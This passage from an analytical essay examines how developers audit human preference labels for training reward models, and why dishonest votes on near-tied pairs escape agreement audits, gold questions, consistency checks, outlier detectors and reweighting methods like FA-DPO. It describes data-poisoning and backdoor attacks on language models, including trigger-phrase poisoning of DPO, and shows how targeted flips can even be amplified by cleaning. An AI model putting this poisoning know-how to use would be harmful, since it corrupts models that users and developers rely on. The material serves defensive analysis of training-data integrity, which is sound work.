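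Honest annotators can also score low. Wullschleger and colleagues warn that the ability estimates could be biased against annotators with valid minority views. Removing annotators can change a dataset considerably. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6 percent of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Their filter selected for inconsistency rather than disagreement with the majority, but an agreement cut-off could have similarly large effects. In the 1,000-label audit, a cut-off of 0.81 would probably remove an annotator who sincerely preferred the less popular response on 200 close pairs (expected score 0.804) and keep one who voted dishonestly on 200 exact ties (expected score 0.824).

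## Test questions, expert checks and asking twice

An agreement audit compares annotators with each other, so it can't detect a dishonest vote where honest annotators split evenly. Auditors can also check votes against known answers, an expert's judgement, or the annotator's own earlier answer. If any of these checks could distinguish dishonest votes from honest ones on near-ties, the third premise of the deniability argument would be false.

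### Gold questions

Gold questions are pairs with known answers that a developer mixes into an annotator's queue. The pair about the president of South Africa would make a good one. An annotator who gets many gold questions wrong probably isn't reading the responses.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, give two requirements for gold questions in preference data. The answer must be certain, because a careful annotator and a guesser look the same on a pair that divides people evenly. The question must also look like ordinary work, or annotators could save their effort for the tests.

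Their selection rule uses a reward model to estimate the preference probability of every pair, then picks the pairs with estimates furthest from one half. Experts can then remove any bad pairs. On most of six preference datasets, the reward model matched the recorded label more than 90 percent of the time for the tenth of pairs it was most certain about. But some honest annotators will get even good gold questions wrong. If an honest annotator has a 95 percent chance of getting each one right, only about 8 percent of honest annotators will get all 50 right, so the pass mark has to be lower than 50.

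To see how people respond to gold questions, the researchers recruited 90 annotators on Prolific, a platform for paid online studies. Each annotator chose the safer response in nine pairs, two of which were gold questions, and could earn a bonus worth half the base pay by getting both right. For half the annotators, the gold questions looked like all the others. The other half saw the same two pairs with an extra line telling them which response to select, as surveys often do to check attention.

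| Type of gold question | Accuracy on other pairs, if passed | Accuracy on other pairs, if failed |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like the others | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that gold questions work better when they look like ordinary pairs. The evidence is thin, since the comparison had only 45 people in each half and seven other pairs per person. One of the instructions was also to select a response with tips for humiliating a former partner, although the task was to choose the safer response, so a conscientious annotator could have failed that check.

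The seven other pairs were fairly clear too, because the researchers kept only those where a reward model gave the recorded winner a probability above 0.9. The experiment therefore suggests that gold questions predict accuracy on clear pairs, but it couldn't measure accuracy on near-ties.

Gold questions leave a serious gap for an auditor looking for malice, because they use only pairs with a clear answer. An attacker who votes dishonestly only on near-ties answers them all honestly, without needing to recognise them as tests. Suppose 98 percent of honest annotators get each gold question right. On 50 gold questions, an honest annotator and this attacker would both average 49 correct answers, while someone who flipped a random quarter of all their labels would average 37.

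A developer could choose gold questions in which the clearly worse response contains a joke. These would catch an annotator who always votes for the response with a joke, but not one who does so only when the responses are otherwise about equally good.

Adding more gold questions doesn't close this gap, and Liu and colleagues prove that it also helps less than expected against carelessness when a bonus depends on the result. Annotators who would pass comfortably can take less care and still pass, so their scores drift towards the pass mark. If the developer sets the contract to keep them at the desired level of care, their chance of missing the bonus shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold questions. Going from 100 questions to 400 cuts that chance by a little more than half.

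### What an expert's check is worth

An expert, such as a manager or senior annotator, can check any pair, including a near-tie. *How Humans Help LLMs*, which shares four authors with the paper on gold questions, works out how much such a check reveals. In its model, an annotator considers a pair carefully with probability η (the Greek letter eta) and otherwise tosses a coin. A careful annotator picks response A with probability p, so the overall chance of picking A is

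ηp + (1 − η)/2 = 1/2 + η(p − 1/2).

The expert picks A with probability pₑ. The same sum as for two annotators then gives

agreement = 1/2 + 2η(p − 1/2)(pₑ − 1/2).

A coin-tosser, with η equal to 0, agrees with the expert half the time. The check is useful to the extent that a fully careful annotator, with η equal to 1, would do better or worse than that. The paper measures this with

c = 4(p − 1/2)(pₑ − 1/2),

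which makes agreement equal to (1 + cη)/2. The size of c, 4|p − 1/2||pₑ − 1/2|, is the value of the check. It is 1 when annotators and expert are all certain, and 0 when either p or pₑ is one half.

| Honest chance of picking A (p) | Expert's chance of picking A (pₑ) | c | Careful annotator's agreement with expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.905 |
| 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.52 |
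| 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.12 | 0.44 |
| 0.50 | any | 0 | 0.50 |

In the fourth row, the expert leans the opposite way from most annotators, so careful work lowers agreement. The average of c over a batch of pairs determines how informative the agreement rate is, and rows like this one offset some of the others in that average.

The number of checks needed for a given accuracy grows at least as fast as 1/c², so pairs like those in the third row need at least 400 times as many checks as pairs like those in the first.

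The paper also calculates the smallest error any test could achieve on four real datasets, even if the auditor knew p exactly. The task was to distinguish a fully careful annotator from one who is careful on, say, 80 or 90 percent of pairs. On PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, where many preferences are close, reducing the error to a reasonable level took 100 to 500 checks per annotator. Skywork, where most pairs are clear, needed far fewer.

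These figures depend on estimates of p from reward models or quality ratings, and a real expert who doesn't know p would presumably need more checks. Assessing an annotator who labels 1,000 pairs a week would mean checking several hundred of them every week. The researchers note that a company with the budget for this could hire the experts to do the labelling, but would then need a way to assess the experts.

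The value formula is about carelessness and doesn't carry over directly to malice. Suppose honest annotators split evenly on jokes, but the expert votes against jokes 90 percent of the time. A careful annotator and a coin-tosser both agree with this expert half the time, while an attacker who always votes for jokes agrees only 10 percent of the time. Comparing votes with the expert's can therefore help detect an attacker who favors jokes, with the usual risk of flagging honest annotators who love them. It would not help with a trait that the expert doesn't consistently favor or oppose.

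### Asking the same annotator twice

Because experts reveal so little about close pairs, *How Humans Help LLMs* proposes self-consistency monitoring. The developer puts some pairs into an annotator's queue twice and counts how often the two answers match. A coin-tosser matches half the time. A careful annotator matches with probability 1 − δ/2, where δ (delta) is the chance that they end up guessing despite being careful. Overall,

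self-agreement = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2.

This has the same form as the expert formula, with 1 − δ in place of c. Asking twice is therefore more informative than an expert check when 1 − δ is larger than the average of c. This should be most likely on close pairs, where c is small, provided people still answer them consistently.

In simulations, asking twice often led to fewer errors than the best possible expert check on the same number of pairs. This is possible because the second answer adds new information. The advantage was largest on PKU-SafeRLHF, where preferences are closest. But the researchers assumed the values of δ and did not ask any annotators twice. They set δ at 0.02 in their main comparison of payment schemes and also tried values up to 0.20.

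Real annotators seem much less consistent. In the three-day repeat from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants chose the same side 68 percent of the time overall. If they were all fully careful, 1 − δ was about 0.36, compared with 0.98 in the main simulation. It was about 0.48 for pairs where they had first judged one response much better, and 0.17 where they had judged it only slightly better. These values may be too low because some participants may have switched to a tie. Still, the researchers found the slight preferences too unreliable to use in training or testing their model.

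Asking twice could still be the better check on close pairs, since its 0.17 is higher than the 0.04 from an expert check when p and pₑ are both 0.6. But it would require at least 30 times as many repeated pairs as the simulation's δ of 0.02 implies. On clear pairs, an expert with a c of 0.81 would do better. The model also assumes that δ is constant, but these results suggest that δ rises as preferences weaken.

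An experiment by Wu also suggests that people hold many of these preferences loosely. Fifty annotators compared AI responses and then explained their choices. Four times per annotator, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had selected. The annotators didn't report 91 percent of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none. The page didn't show the two responses side by side, so some annotators may have forgotten which one they had chosen. Others may have noticed the swap but not reported it. The experiment doesn't show how they would have chosen if asked again, but it makes a δ of 0.02 look optimistic.

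Repeats need careful design. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), a study in which people rated how similar two responses were, showed pairs again after a substantial delay and in reverse order. The delay makes it harder to repeat an answer from memory. In preference labelling, the reversal would also expose someone who always picks the response on the left, because they would contradict themselves on every reversed pair instead of looking perfectly consistent.

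### Consistent for the wrong reason

*How Humans Help LLMs* states that its annotators are tired, unqualified or saving effort, not malicious. An attacker who follows a rule, such as always choosing the response with a joke, gives the same answer every time, whichever response is shown first, and so passes the consistency check with a perfect score.

The paper's payment schemes would even reward the attacker's consistency. One pays a bonus if enough of the repeated answers match, and another pays more for each match. On 100 repeated ties, an honest annotator with no preference would give matching answers about 50 times, and the attacker would do so all 100 times.

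Filtering out inconsistent answers has the same problem. Ghafouri and colleagues treat stability over time as a mark of a genuine preference, and suggest excluding or giving less weight to answers that look like guesses because they change without good reason. They also point out that annotators with different ideas of "helpful" can each be perfectly consistent. An attacker can be too, so on near-ties this filter would remove the votes of honest annotators who have no real preference and keep the attacker's.

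Another way to ask twice is to show annotators their earlier labels and reasons and ask whether they still agree. *VariErr NLI* (2024) did this for 500 sentence pairs on which people had disagreed about whether one sentence followed from the other. Fewer pairs had competing labels after the annotators reviewed their own work, and fewer still after they reviewed each other's. The study concludes that errors often go unnoticed among honest differences of opinion.

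This could help an auditor remove mistakes, which would leave less disagreement for an attacker to hide in. But an attacker can stand by a false label, and a plausible reason for preferring a joke isn't hard to write. In Wu's experiment, annotators' explanations for choices they had never made were no different from genuine ones in length or writing time.

### Too consistent to be honest?

The attacker's perfect consistency score might be a clue. An honest annotator who is indifferent on ten pairs has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of repeating all ten choices when asked again, while someone who always votes for the joke would repeat them every time. This is an inference from the consistency model, which the paper uses only to measure care.

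An auditor can use this test without naming the trait, because a rule about jokes, a company's products or a political question would produce the same excess of repeated choices. The auditor must, however, know how often honest annotators repeat their choices. If the rate is 59 percent, as it was for slight preferences in the three-day study, 13 repeated pairs without a change of mind give a likelihood ratio of about 1,000. Screening 1,000 annotators to the same standard as before requires a ratio of about a million, which takes 26 such pairs.

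Asking twice is poor at detecting a partial lean. An attacker who picks the joke on a random 60 percent of ties matches their own earlier answer 52 percent of the time, barely above the 50 percent expected from an indifferent annotator. Reaching a likelihood ratio of 1,000 between the two would take about 8,600 repeated pairs, compared with about 340 single labels for an auditor who knows which trait the attacker favors.

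A more basic objection is that honest people with firm views are consistent too, like the annotator who always prefers responses that offer comfort through faith. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which presents a statistical framework for human labelling, found in its case study that disagreement came from annotators' stable tendencies rather than random noise. If that is typical of preference labels, a test for excess consistency would flag many honest annotators.

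Repeated questions across the whole pool can show how many honest annotators make the same choice every time. A repeat rate of 59 percent could mean that everyone leans slightly, picking their favoured side about 71 percent of the time, or that 17 percent of annotators have firm views and the rest are indifferent. In the second case, about 170 of every 1,000 honest annotators would repeat every choice. If one annotator in 1,000 is an attacker, someone who repeats all 26 choices would still have only about a 1 in 170 chance of being the attacker.

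The auditor can improve these odds by using only pairs on which annotators in the pool, when asked twice, give the same answer close to half the time, since few honest annotators can have firm views on such pairs. If the repeat rate is 51 percent, at most 2 percent of honest annotators can. But measuring the rate that precisely takes thousands of repeated judgements, and the attacker's trait has to appear in the remaining pairs.

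## Outlier detection and label cleaning

Auditors use agreement audits, gold questions and repeated pairs to evaluate annotators, so they have to know who gave each label. Outlier detectors score individual labels, so a developer can run them on a dataset with no record of the annotators, then delete the most suspicious labels, reverse them, or give them less weight in training. If a detector could pick out dishonest votes on near-ties, the third premise of the deniability argument would fail.

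### Three ways to score a label

In loss-based filtering, the developer trains a reward model on the labels and removes those with the highest loss (the training penalty, −log q). These are the labels that most contradict what the model learned from the rest.

Neighbour disagreement compares each item's label with the labels of similar items. In a set of labelled photographs, the auditor might find the 20 images most similar to each one and count how many have a different label. A photograph labelled "cat" is suspicious if nearly all its neighbours are labelled "dog". For preference data, the neighbours could be pairs with similar feature differences. If only one response in a pair has a joke, the auditor can check how annotators voted on the 20 most similar pairs.

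Confident learning uses the data to set thresholds for flagging suspect labels. The auditor splits the dataset into parts and predicts the labels in each part with a model trained on the others, so no label affects its own prediction. The threshold for each possible label is the average probability that the model predicts for it among the items that carry it. An item is suspect if the predicted probability of a different label exceeds that label's threshold.

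### Why ties escape

On an exact tie, a well-trained model gives each response a probability of 0.5, so either label has a loss of 0.69. When the model gives the more popular response a probability of 0.95, a label favoring that response has a loss of 0.05, and a label favoring the other has a loss of 3.0.

Suppose a dataset has 800 of these clear pairs and 200 exact ties, with one label each, and an attacker cast 20 of the votes on ties. About 40 of the labels on clear pairs will be honest votes for the unpopular response. A filter that removes the 40 labels with the highest loss removes those honest votes and none of the attacker's. To remove the attacker's labels, the developer has to lower the cut-off to 0.69, which also removes every honest label on a tie. That deletes 240 labels, 220 of them honest.

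The other two detectors have the same limit. On a tie, about ten of the 20 neighbours disagree with either label, compared with about 19 for an unpopular label on a clear pair. Confident learning would flag a label in this dataset only if the model gave the rejected response a probability of at least about 0.82. On a tie the model gives it 0.5, so the label is never flagged. The third premise therefore holds for these detectors on exact ties, where an honest vote and a dishonest one get the same score.

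A larger attack can make the honest votes look worse. Suppose a fifth of the votes on ties come from attackers who always pick the joke, so the votes split 60 to 40 in its favour. A model trained on those labels gives votes for the joke a loss of 0.51 and votes against it, all of them honest, a loss of 0.92. Now suppose the developer uses the neighbour check to delete every label that more than half of its 20 neighbours contradict. This removes about three quarters of the votes against the joke and an eighth of the votes for it, leaving a split of about 84 to 16. The cleaning would therefore shift the split towards the joke by more than the attackers' own votes did.

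### An audit of image labels

The closest direct test of these detectors against deliberate label changes is *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, October 2026), which studied images rather than preferences. It used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and an existing attack called FLIP, which changes 3 percent of the labels and leaves the images unchanged. A network trained on the altered labels still classifies ordinary photographs well. But when the attacker adds a faint wave pattern to a photograph of a truck, the network classifies it as a deer 99.7 percent of the time.

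Dey and Islam changed only the features used to judge which images are similar, keeping the detector and the labels fixed. They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen flipped label as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unflipped one, so guessing scores 0.5. In an attack that made the network classify dogs as cats, the neighbour check scored 0.546 with features from a network trained on the altered labels and 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public image model not trained on those labels.

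The trouble came from fitting the false labels, not from training on labels in general. When the same network was trained on correct labels, the check scored 0.995. As a network learns to call certain dogs cats, its features for those dogs move towards those of the cats, so the dogs' new neighbours are also labelled as cats.

Loss-based filtering on the network trained with the altered labels reached an AUROC of 0.757 for dogs and cats, better than the neighbour check on that network's features. But to catch 90 percent of the flipped labels, it had to delete 29,393 correctly labelled images. A "prototype" audit, which compares each image's DINOv2 features with the average for each class, had to delete only 2,082.

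This suggests that auditors of preference data should avoid relying on a reward model trained on the suspect labels, and could instead take features from a language model that was not trained on them. However, DINOv2's features already captured so much about these photographs that copying the labels of an image's nearest neighbours gives the right class 96.3 percent of the time. A language model could surely recognise a joke, but no amount of knowledge would let it determine the right label when two responses are tied.

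#### Labels that could change unnoticed

Dey and Islam also counted how many labels an attacker could change without making them stand out from the labels of neighbouring images. For dogs relabelled as cats, this is the number of dogs for which at least half of the nearest neighbours are cats. They could calculate the count before any attack because it requires only the features and the correct labels. They then attacked four combinations of classes, removed the labels that the prototype audit rated most suspicious, and retrained the network.

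| Attack | Labels that could change unnoticed | Success without audit | Success after audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | 0 | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| Car to truck | 72 | 99.4% | 24.6% |
| Cat to dog | 82 | 94.4% | 24.4% |
| Dog to cat | 265 | 94.7% | 24.3% |

The audit stopped the attack in cases where the count was zero, but the attack still succeeded about 24 percent of the time in the others. A small part of that 24 percent was ordinary error, since a network trained on correct labels also mistakes about 6 percent of dogs with the wave pattern for cats.

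Only one attack provides evidence for the zero case. Of the 90 combinations of classes, 29 have a count of zero, and the researchers trained networks for only one of them, trucks and deer, which may have been easy for some other reason. Among the other three attacks, the count ranged from 72 to 265 but made no difference to how much survived.

If we applied the same count to preferences, every exact tie would qualify, because about half of its neighbours already carry each label. In the dataset of 1,000 pairs, an attacker would have 200 labels to choose from. The comparison is loose, since a photograph of a dog has a correct label and a tie doesn't. The attacks also have different aims. FLIP trains a model to respond to a hidden pattern, while a campaign for jokes tries to shift the model's general preferences.

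#### Better detection, worse protection

A higher AUROC for detection didn't always mean a safer network. On dogs and cats, confident learning had an AUROC of 0.959 and the prototype audit 0.951. But when each removed the same number of images, the attack still worked 67.3 percent of the time after confident learning and 25.7 percent after the prototype audit. AUROC depends on the whole ranking, most of which is images no one would delete. Protection depends on how many flipped labels are near the top, where the prototype audit put far more of them.

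The prototype audit found only 1.4 percent of the flips on dogs and cats when the attacker chose flips to evade it. The neighbour check, which had done worse until then, found 58.5 percent of the same flips. Catching more flips didn't necessarily weaken the attack. In another test against flips chosen this way, one audit caught 45 percent and the other 28 percent, but the attack's success rate differed by only about two percentage points, which could be chance.

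Dey and Islam recommend judging an audit by the retrained model. For preference data, a developer could train a model on the cleaned labels and check how often it jokes, but would first have to think to check for jokes.

### Defences tested on preferences

Earlier experiments on preference labels give little reason to expect better results. In 2024, Wu and colleagues attacked a reward model built on LLaMA-7B, an early open language model. They flipped labels in a safety dataset of 30,000 pairs to make one chosen response outscore the others. Flipping 0.3 percent of the labels, about 90, achieved this almost every time and hardly affected the model's accuracy. They attribute this to the many near-identical responses in the dataset. They also tested several defences designed for other kinds of poisoning, but the attack remained nearly 100 percent effective.

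These flips were probably not near-ties, because the attack targeted the response that an honestly trained model rated lowest, and many of those comparisons must have had a clear winner. Detectors should therefore have had a better chance of catching them than they would against an attacker who flipped only near-ties. However, the test on language models was a single run, and the defences worked inconsistently in the other settings, which included simulated robots, video games and product reviews.

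*Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on models trained with DPO, using 42,537 pairs from Anthropic's older harmlessness data and three open models with about 7 billion parameters each. An attacker who could both flip labels and add a trigger phrase to prompts could make the model harmful whenever the phrase appeared by altering as little as 0.5 percent of the data. An attacker who could only flip labels needed to alter about 25 percent, which the researchers call impractical.

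Wu and colleagues' attack needed far fewer labels because raising one response above the others is a much narrower goal than making a model harmful in general. A campaign to favor jokes, or one company's products, would presumably need a number in between.

With 5 percent of the data poisoned, Pathmanathan and colleagues removed the 10 percent of pairs with the highest loss and missed most of the poisoned ones. Removing the 10 percent with the lowest loss caught about 60 percent of one type of poisoned pair, but few of the other two types. The model had trained on the false labels and may have learned some especially well, which would explain their low loss. A developer wouldn't know in advance whether to remove the pairs with the highest loss or the lowest. Two other checks, for unusual patterns in the model's features and gradients, also failed.

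#### Telling the detector what to look for

Detection improves when the auditor knows which bias to look for. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* flipped 6.56 percent of the labels on 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's data to favour longer responses. It then scored each training label by its effect on the model's errors on a validation set in which the shorter response had won. This detector had an AUROC of 0.80. For flips that favoured flattery or agreement with the user, with a matching validation set, the AUROC was 0.711. Detectors based on neighbours or the model's confidence scored about 0.6.

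As few as 50 validation pairs were enough, but they had to resemble the training data. With a validation set from Nvidia's HelpSteer2, the AUROC fell to 0.62. The method also flags many correct labels. When people reviewed the 100 most suspicious labels in the original data, with no added flips, they judged 47 wrong, 38 correct and 15 to be ties. In a random sample, they judged 13 wrong.

An auditor worried about jokes could build a validation set the same way, from pairs where the response without a joke won. But the detector would flag honest votes for jokes too, because they push the model in the same direction as dishonest ones.

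#### Cleaning without a correct answer

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four public datasets, judging each by the model trained on the cleaned data. Removing suspect pairs generally worked better than reversing their labels. Many of the suspect pairs had vague prompts or two poor responses, which reversing the label can't fix, and some had been labeled correctly in the first place.

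The most successful method used a vote of six public reward models and removed a pair if more than half of them scored the response that the annotator had rejected higher than the one the annotator chose. Models trained on the remaining pairs had the highest average reward on all four datasets, as measured by a separate reward model. The six voting models met Dey and Islam's recommendation because the developer hadn't trained them on the labels under audit.

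Even so, the vote wouldn't separate honest from dishonest labels on ties. Yeh and Li found that when the vote and a single AI judge disagreed about a pair, the two responses were usually of similar quality. If six judges each chose at random on a tie, more than half would reject the annotator's choice about a third of the time, whether or not the annotator was honest. If the judges all disliked jokes, they would remove both honest and dishonest labels that favored jokes, and the remaining labels would reflect the judges' taste instead of the annotators'.

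Yeh and Li acknowledge that they can't tell how many bad labels a method caught or how many good ones it removed, because preference data have no ground truth. A higher average reward is also weak evidence that a model is safe from a targeted campaign. The model could write better answers overall and still praise one company's products too often.

### Wrong labels among hard pairs

In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) treated existing human labels as correct, which let them measure errors. They relabeled two datasets with the language model GPT-4o and trained a reward model on its choices. They then ranked the pairs by how much higher the reward model scored GPT-4o's chosen response than the other one.

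Labels at the top of the ranking were mostly right. In the middle, the researchers expected accuracy just above 50 percent, so the reward difference was almost no help in judging whether a particular label was right. Towards the bottom, wrong labels were mixed with pairs that were hard to judge. At the very end, the reward model disagreed so strongly with GPT-4o's labels that the researchers reversed them without asking anyone.

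After humans labeled selected pairs near the bottom, 6 percent of Anthropic's data, the reward model reached 89.6 percent accuracy on new pairs, compared with 74.7 percent for GPT-4o's own choices. But many of GPT-4o's errors contradicted preferences that the reward model could learn from the other labels. An attacker who votes only on ties doesn't contradict any such preference.

The experiment suggests a way to undo dishonest votes without identifying them. If trusted annotators relabelled every near-tie, their votes on exact ties would split evenly and the lean towards jokes would disappear. But this would be expensive, because the developer would have to relabel honest votes along with dishonest ones. The researchers avoided collecting human labels in the middle of the ranking because they considered it inefficient.

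Dropping near-ties would take less work, and Nvidia already excluded pairs with an average rating of zero from reward-model training. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that weak preferences matter less for a model's writing. Giving strong preferences more influence in training made the model worse at predicting which response would win but better at writing responses. However, the study reduced the influence of weak preferences without removing them, and its labels came from AI judges, so the result may not apply to human near-ties.

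### Reweighting by the chance of a flip

A developer can also keep every label and vary how much the model learns from it. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, do this with a method called Flipping-Aware DPO (FA-DPO). They treat labelling as two steps. The annotator first chooses honestly, and then something reverses the label with probability ε (epsilon), which can differ from pair to pair. The cause might be distraction or deliberate tampering. If p is the honest chance of picking the recorded winner, the chance of seeing that label is

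(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

FA-DPO uses this in place of p in the training penalty. When ε is 0, it is the same as ordinary DPO. As ε rises, the label has less effect, and at 0.5 it has none. Above 0.5, the model learns the opposite of the labeled preference. On a pair where the model currently gives each response a probability of 0.5, an ε of 0.3 reduces the label's effect to 40 percent of normal.

The method estimates ε during training from the lengths of the two responses and the probabilities and rewards the model assigns to them. In simulations with 40 percent of labels flipped in UltraFeedback, a small model trained with FA-DPO predicted 70.8 percent of preferences correctly, compared with 51.9 percent for ordinary DPO and 54.1 percent for the best of the other methods. With Llama 3.1, a larger model, FA-DPO reached 78.9 percent and DPO 65.0 percent.

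These simulations suited FA-DPO because the researchers chose which labels to flip using a formula based on the same kinds of features that FA-DPO can use to estimate ε. They also removed the roughly 30% of UltraFeedback pairs with the smallest score differences before adding flips. The experiment shows that FA-DPO can learn to correct errors that follow a pattern such as length, but it excluded the close pairs that a careful attacker would target.

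FA-DPO also has a problem with flips aimed in one direction. The features it uses to estimate ε are the same whichever response won, so a vote for the joke and a vote against it get the same ε. Trim-K has a similar problem because it selects pairs by the size of their feature difference, regardless of how people voted.

Take the ties on which attackers cast a fifth of the votes and the joke wins 60 percent of the time. Half of the attackers' votes match what an honest annotator would have chosen, so one label in ten is false. Suppose FA-DPO estimates this exactly and sets ε to 0.1. It then fits the value of p that satisfies

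0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.6,

which is 0.625. Ordinary DPO would have learned 0.6, and the honest figure is 0.5, so the correction makes the model's taste for jokes stronger.

The same correction would be right if the flips were random. When 62.5 percent of honest annotators prefer the joke and a tenth of all labels are reversed at random, the joke wins 60 percent of the votes, and FA-DPO recovers the original 62.5. Random flips move the vote towards an even split, so FA-DPO moves its estimate away from one. This makes the error worse when targeted flips have already moved a tied comparison away from an even split.

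A developer could instead give less weight only to votes for the joke. But to choose the right weight, they would have to suspect a campaign about jokes and know that honest annotators split evenly on these pairs. The likelihood-ratio test requires the same two pieces of information.

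## Why the most informative labels are the hardest to verify

Agreement audits, gold questions, expert checks and outlier detectors all lose power as the preference probability, p, approaches one half. A developer could respond by collecting fewer labels on close pairs, but those labels usually give a reward model more information than labels on clear pairs whose responses differ equally in their features. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information in a label rises in exact proportion to the fall in agreement.

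### Information and agreement

Fisher information measures how precisely an observation pins down an unknown quantity. For a preference label, the unknown is the reward difference, d. The information is the square of the rate at which p changes with d, divided by the variance of the label. In the Bradley-Terry model, both the rate and the variance equal p(1 − p), so

information about d = p(1 − p).

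Let d be the difference in score between two responses, and p the probability that an honest labeler prefers the first. A label gives the most information about d on an exact tie, where p is most sensitive to d. Raising d by 0.1 raises p by about 2.5 percentage points on a tie, but by only about half a point when p is 0.95. With 100 honest labels on one pair, the standard error of the estimate of d is 0.20 on a tie and 0.46 when p is 0.95.

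The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the information a comparison provides about a reward model's weights as p(1 − p) times the square of the feature difference. Doubling the feature difference at the same p therefore quadruples the information.

The result also depends on which quantity the developer wants to estimate. For p itself, the information would be 1/(p(1 − p)), which is smallest on a tie. Reward models learn d, so the first formula applies.

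To measure how easily an auditor can verify a label, take the chance that two honest annotators agree, p² + (1 − p)², and correct it for guessing as kappa does, by doubling it and subtracting one. The result is (2p − 1)², which is also the value of an expert check in *How Humans Help LLMs* when the expert votes like everyone else. If information is scaled so that a tie scores 1, it becomes 4p(1 − p), and

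4p(1 − p) + (2p − 1)² = 4p − 4p² + 4p² − 4p + 1 = 1.

Two honest annotators disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). Information is twice that rate and verifiability is one minus twice that rate, so they add up to one.

| Preference probability (p) | Information | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.81 |

Moving from p = 0.95 to p = 0.6 makes a label about five times as informative but, as calculated earlier, multiplies the number of expert checks by at least 400. Moving back from 0.6 to 0.75 gives up about a fifth of the information but cuts the number of checks by a factor of almost 40. A developer who avoids the very closest pairs therefore loses little information and needs far fewer checks to audit the labels.

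### Asking about the pairs a model is least sure of

Developers often have more pairs than they can afford to label. In active learning, the model helps choose which pairs people see. *CoAct* (2026), a paper on combining human and AI labels, describes one common rule, which is to pick the pairs whose winner the model is least certain about. If the model's predictions are accurate, these pairs are near-ties.

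In the 1,000-label audit described earlier, an annotator judged 800 clear pairs and 200 exact ties. Suppose active learning reverses the mix to 200 clear pairs and 800 ties. An attacker who always votes for the response with a joke on ties now changes about 400 labels instead of 100, and an agreement audit still gives the attacker the same expected score as an honest annotator. The auditor also gets more labels on close pairs, which helps a likelihood-ratio test if the auditor can name the trait the attacker favors.

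Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue for collecting labels on near-ties. They want a reward model that picks the right winner on every pair. For each pair, they subtract the size of the predicted reward difference from its margin of error, then request a label for the pair with the largest result. A pair with a wide margin of error can be labeled later if its winner is already clear.

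A simplified version of their example has 100 pairs, each testing a separate feature. The reward difference is 1 on 99 of them and 0.05 on the last. If we ignore constants and logarithms, a method that spreads labels evenly needs 100/0.05², or 40,000 labels. Zhao and Jun's rule needs about 100 + 1/0.05², or 500, and uses 400 of them on the near-tie.

Choosing the pairs with the smallest predicted difference, which Zhao and Jun call uncertainty sampling, can work badly, though. In their simulation, 60 pairs had large reward differences, while the other 40 had small differences and all tested much the same thing. Uncertainty sampling concentrated on the 40 and collected too little information about the rest. It did much worse than the other methods, including random selection. On Anthropic's older preference data, it started slowly but eventually came close to Zhao and Jun's own rule, which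 was the most accurate method they compared.

Other systems that select by uncertainty may not favour near-ties. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee et al., 2026) tested a rule that first picks prompts on which the model's responses are least predictable, then picks the pairs with the largest predicted reward difference. The rule had no consistent advantage over random selection and took about 20 times as long per round. The paper tested only this rule, on models with up to 7 billion parameters, using labels from AI judges. Still, if random selection works about as well for a developer's own model, the developer can use it to avoid filling the queue with near-ties.

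### When the model is unsure but people agree

The main objection to the trade-off is that it assumes annotators are uncertain about the same pairs as the model. A model can give two responses equal scores because it hasn't learned the difference. Suppose a reward model has seen few questions about politics and can't choose between the two responses about the president of South Africa. Annotators can easily tell which is better, so their labels teach the model something new and are easy for an auditor to check. If active learning mostly finds pairs like this, the most informative labels are also among the easiest to verify.

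The objection depends on a distinction between two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more labels reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in the labels, such as real disagreement between annotators, and collecting more labels does not reduce it. A predicted probability of 0.5 can reflect either kind.

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, proposed a selection rule that separates them. Their model keeps a range of plausible settings for its parameters instead of a single best guess. The rule picks the pair with the largest expected information gain:

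expected gain = uncertainty about the label − average uncertainty if the parameters were known.

The first term includes both kinds of uncertainty and the second includes only disagreement, so subtracting the second leaves the uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. The gain is large when each plausible parameter setting predicts a clear winner but the settings differ on which one. Houlsby and colleagues prove that the gain equals the expected reduction in uncertainty about the parameters, which is much harder to compute directly. They also warn that systems using only the first term can keep selecting noisy cases that would add little information.

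We measure uncertainty by entropy, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is 0.69 nats when p is 0.5 and 0.20 when p is 0.95. The table compares three models that all predict 0.5. In the second and third rows, the model assigns equal probability to two values of p.

| What the model believes about p | Uncertainty about the label | Part due to disagreement | Expected gain | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
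| Certainly 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Either 0.25 or 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Either 0.05 or 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.81 |

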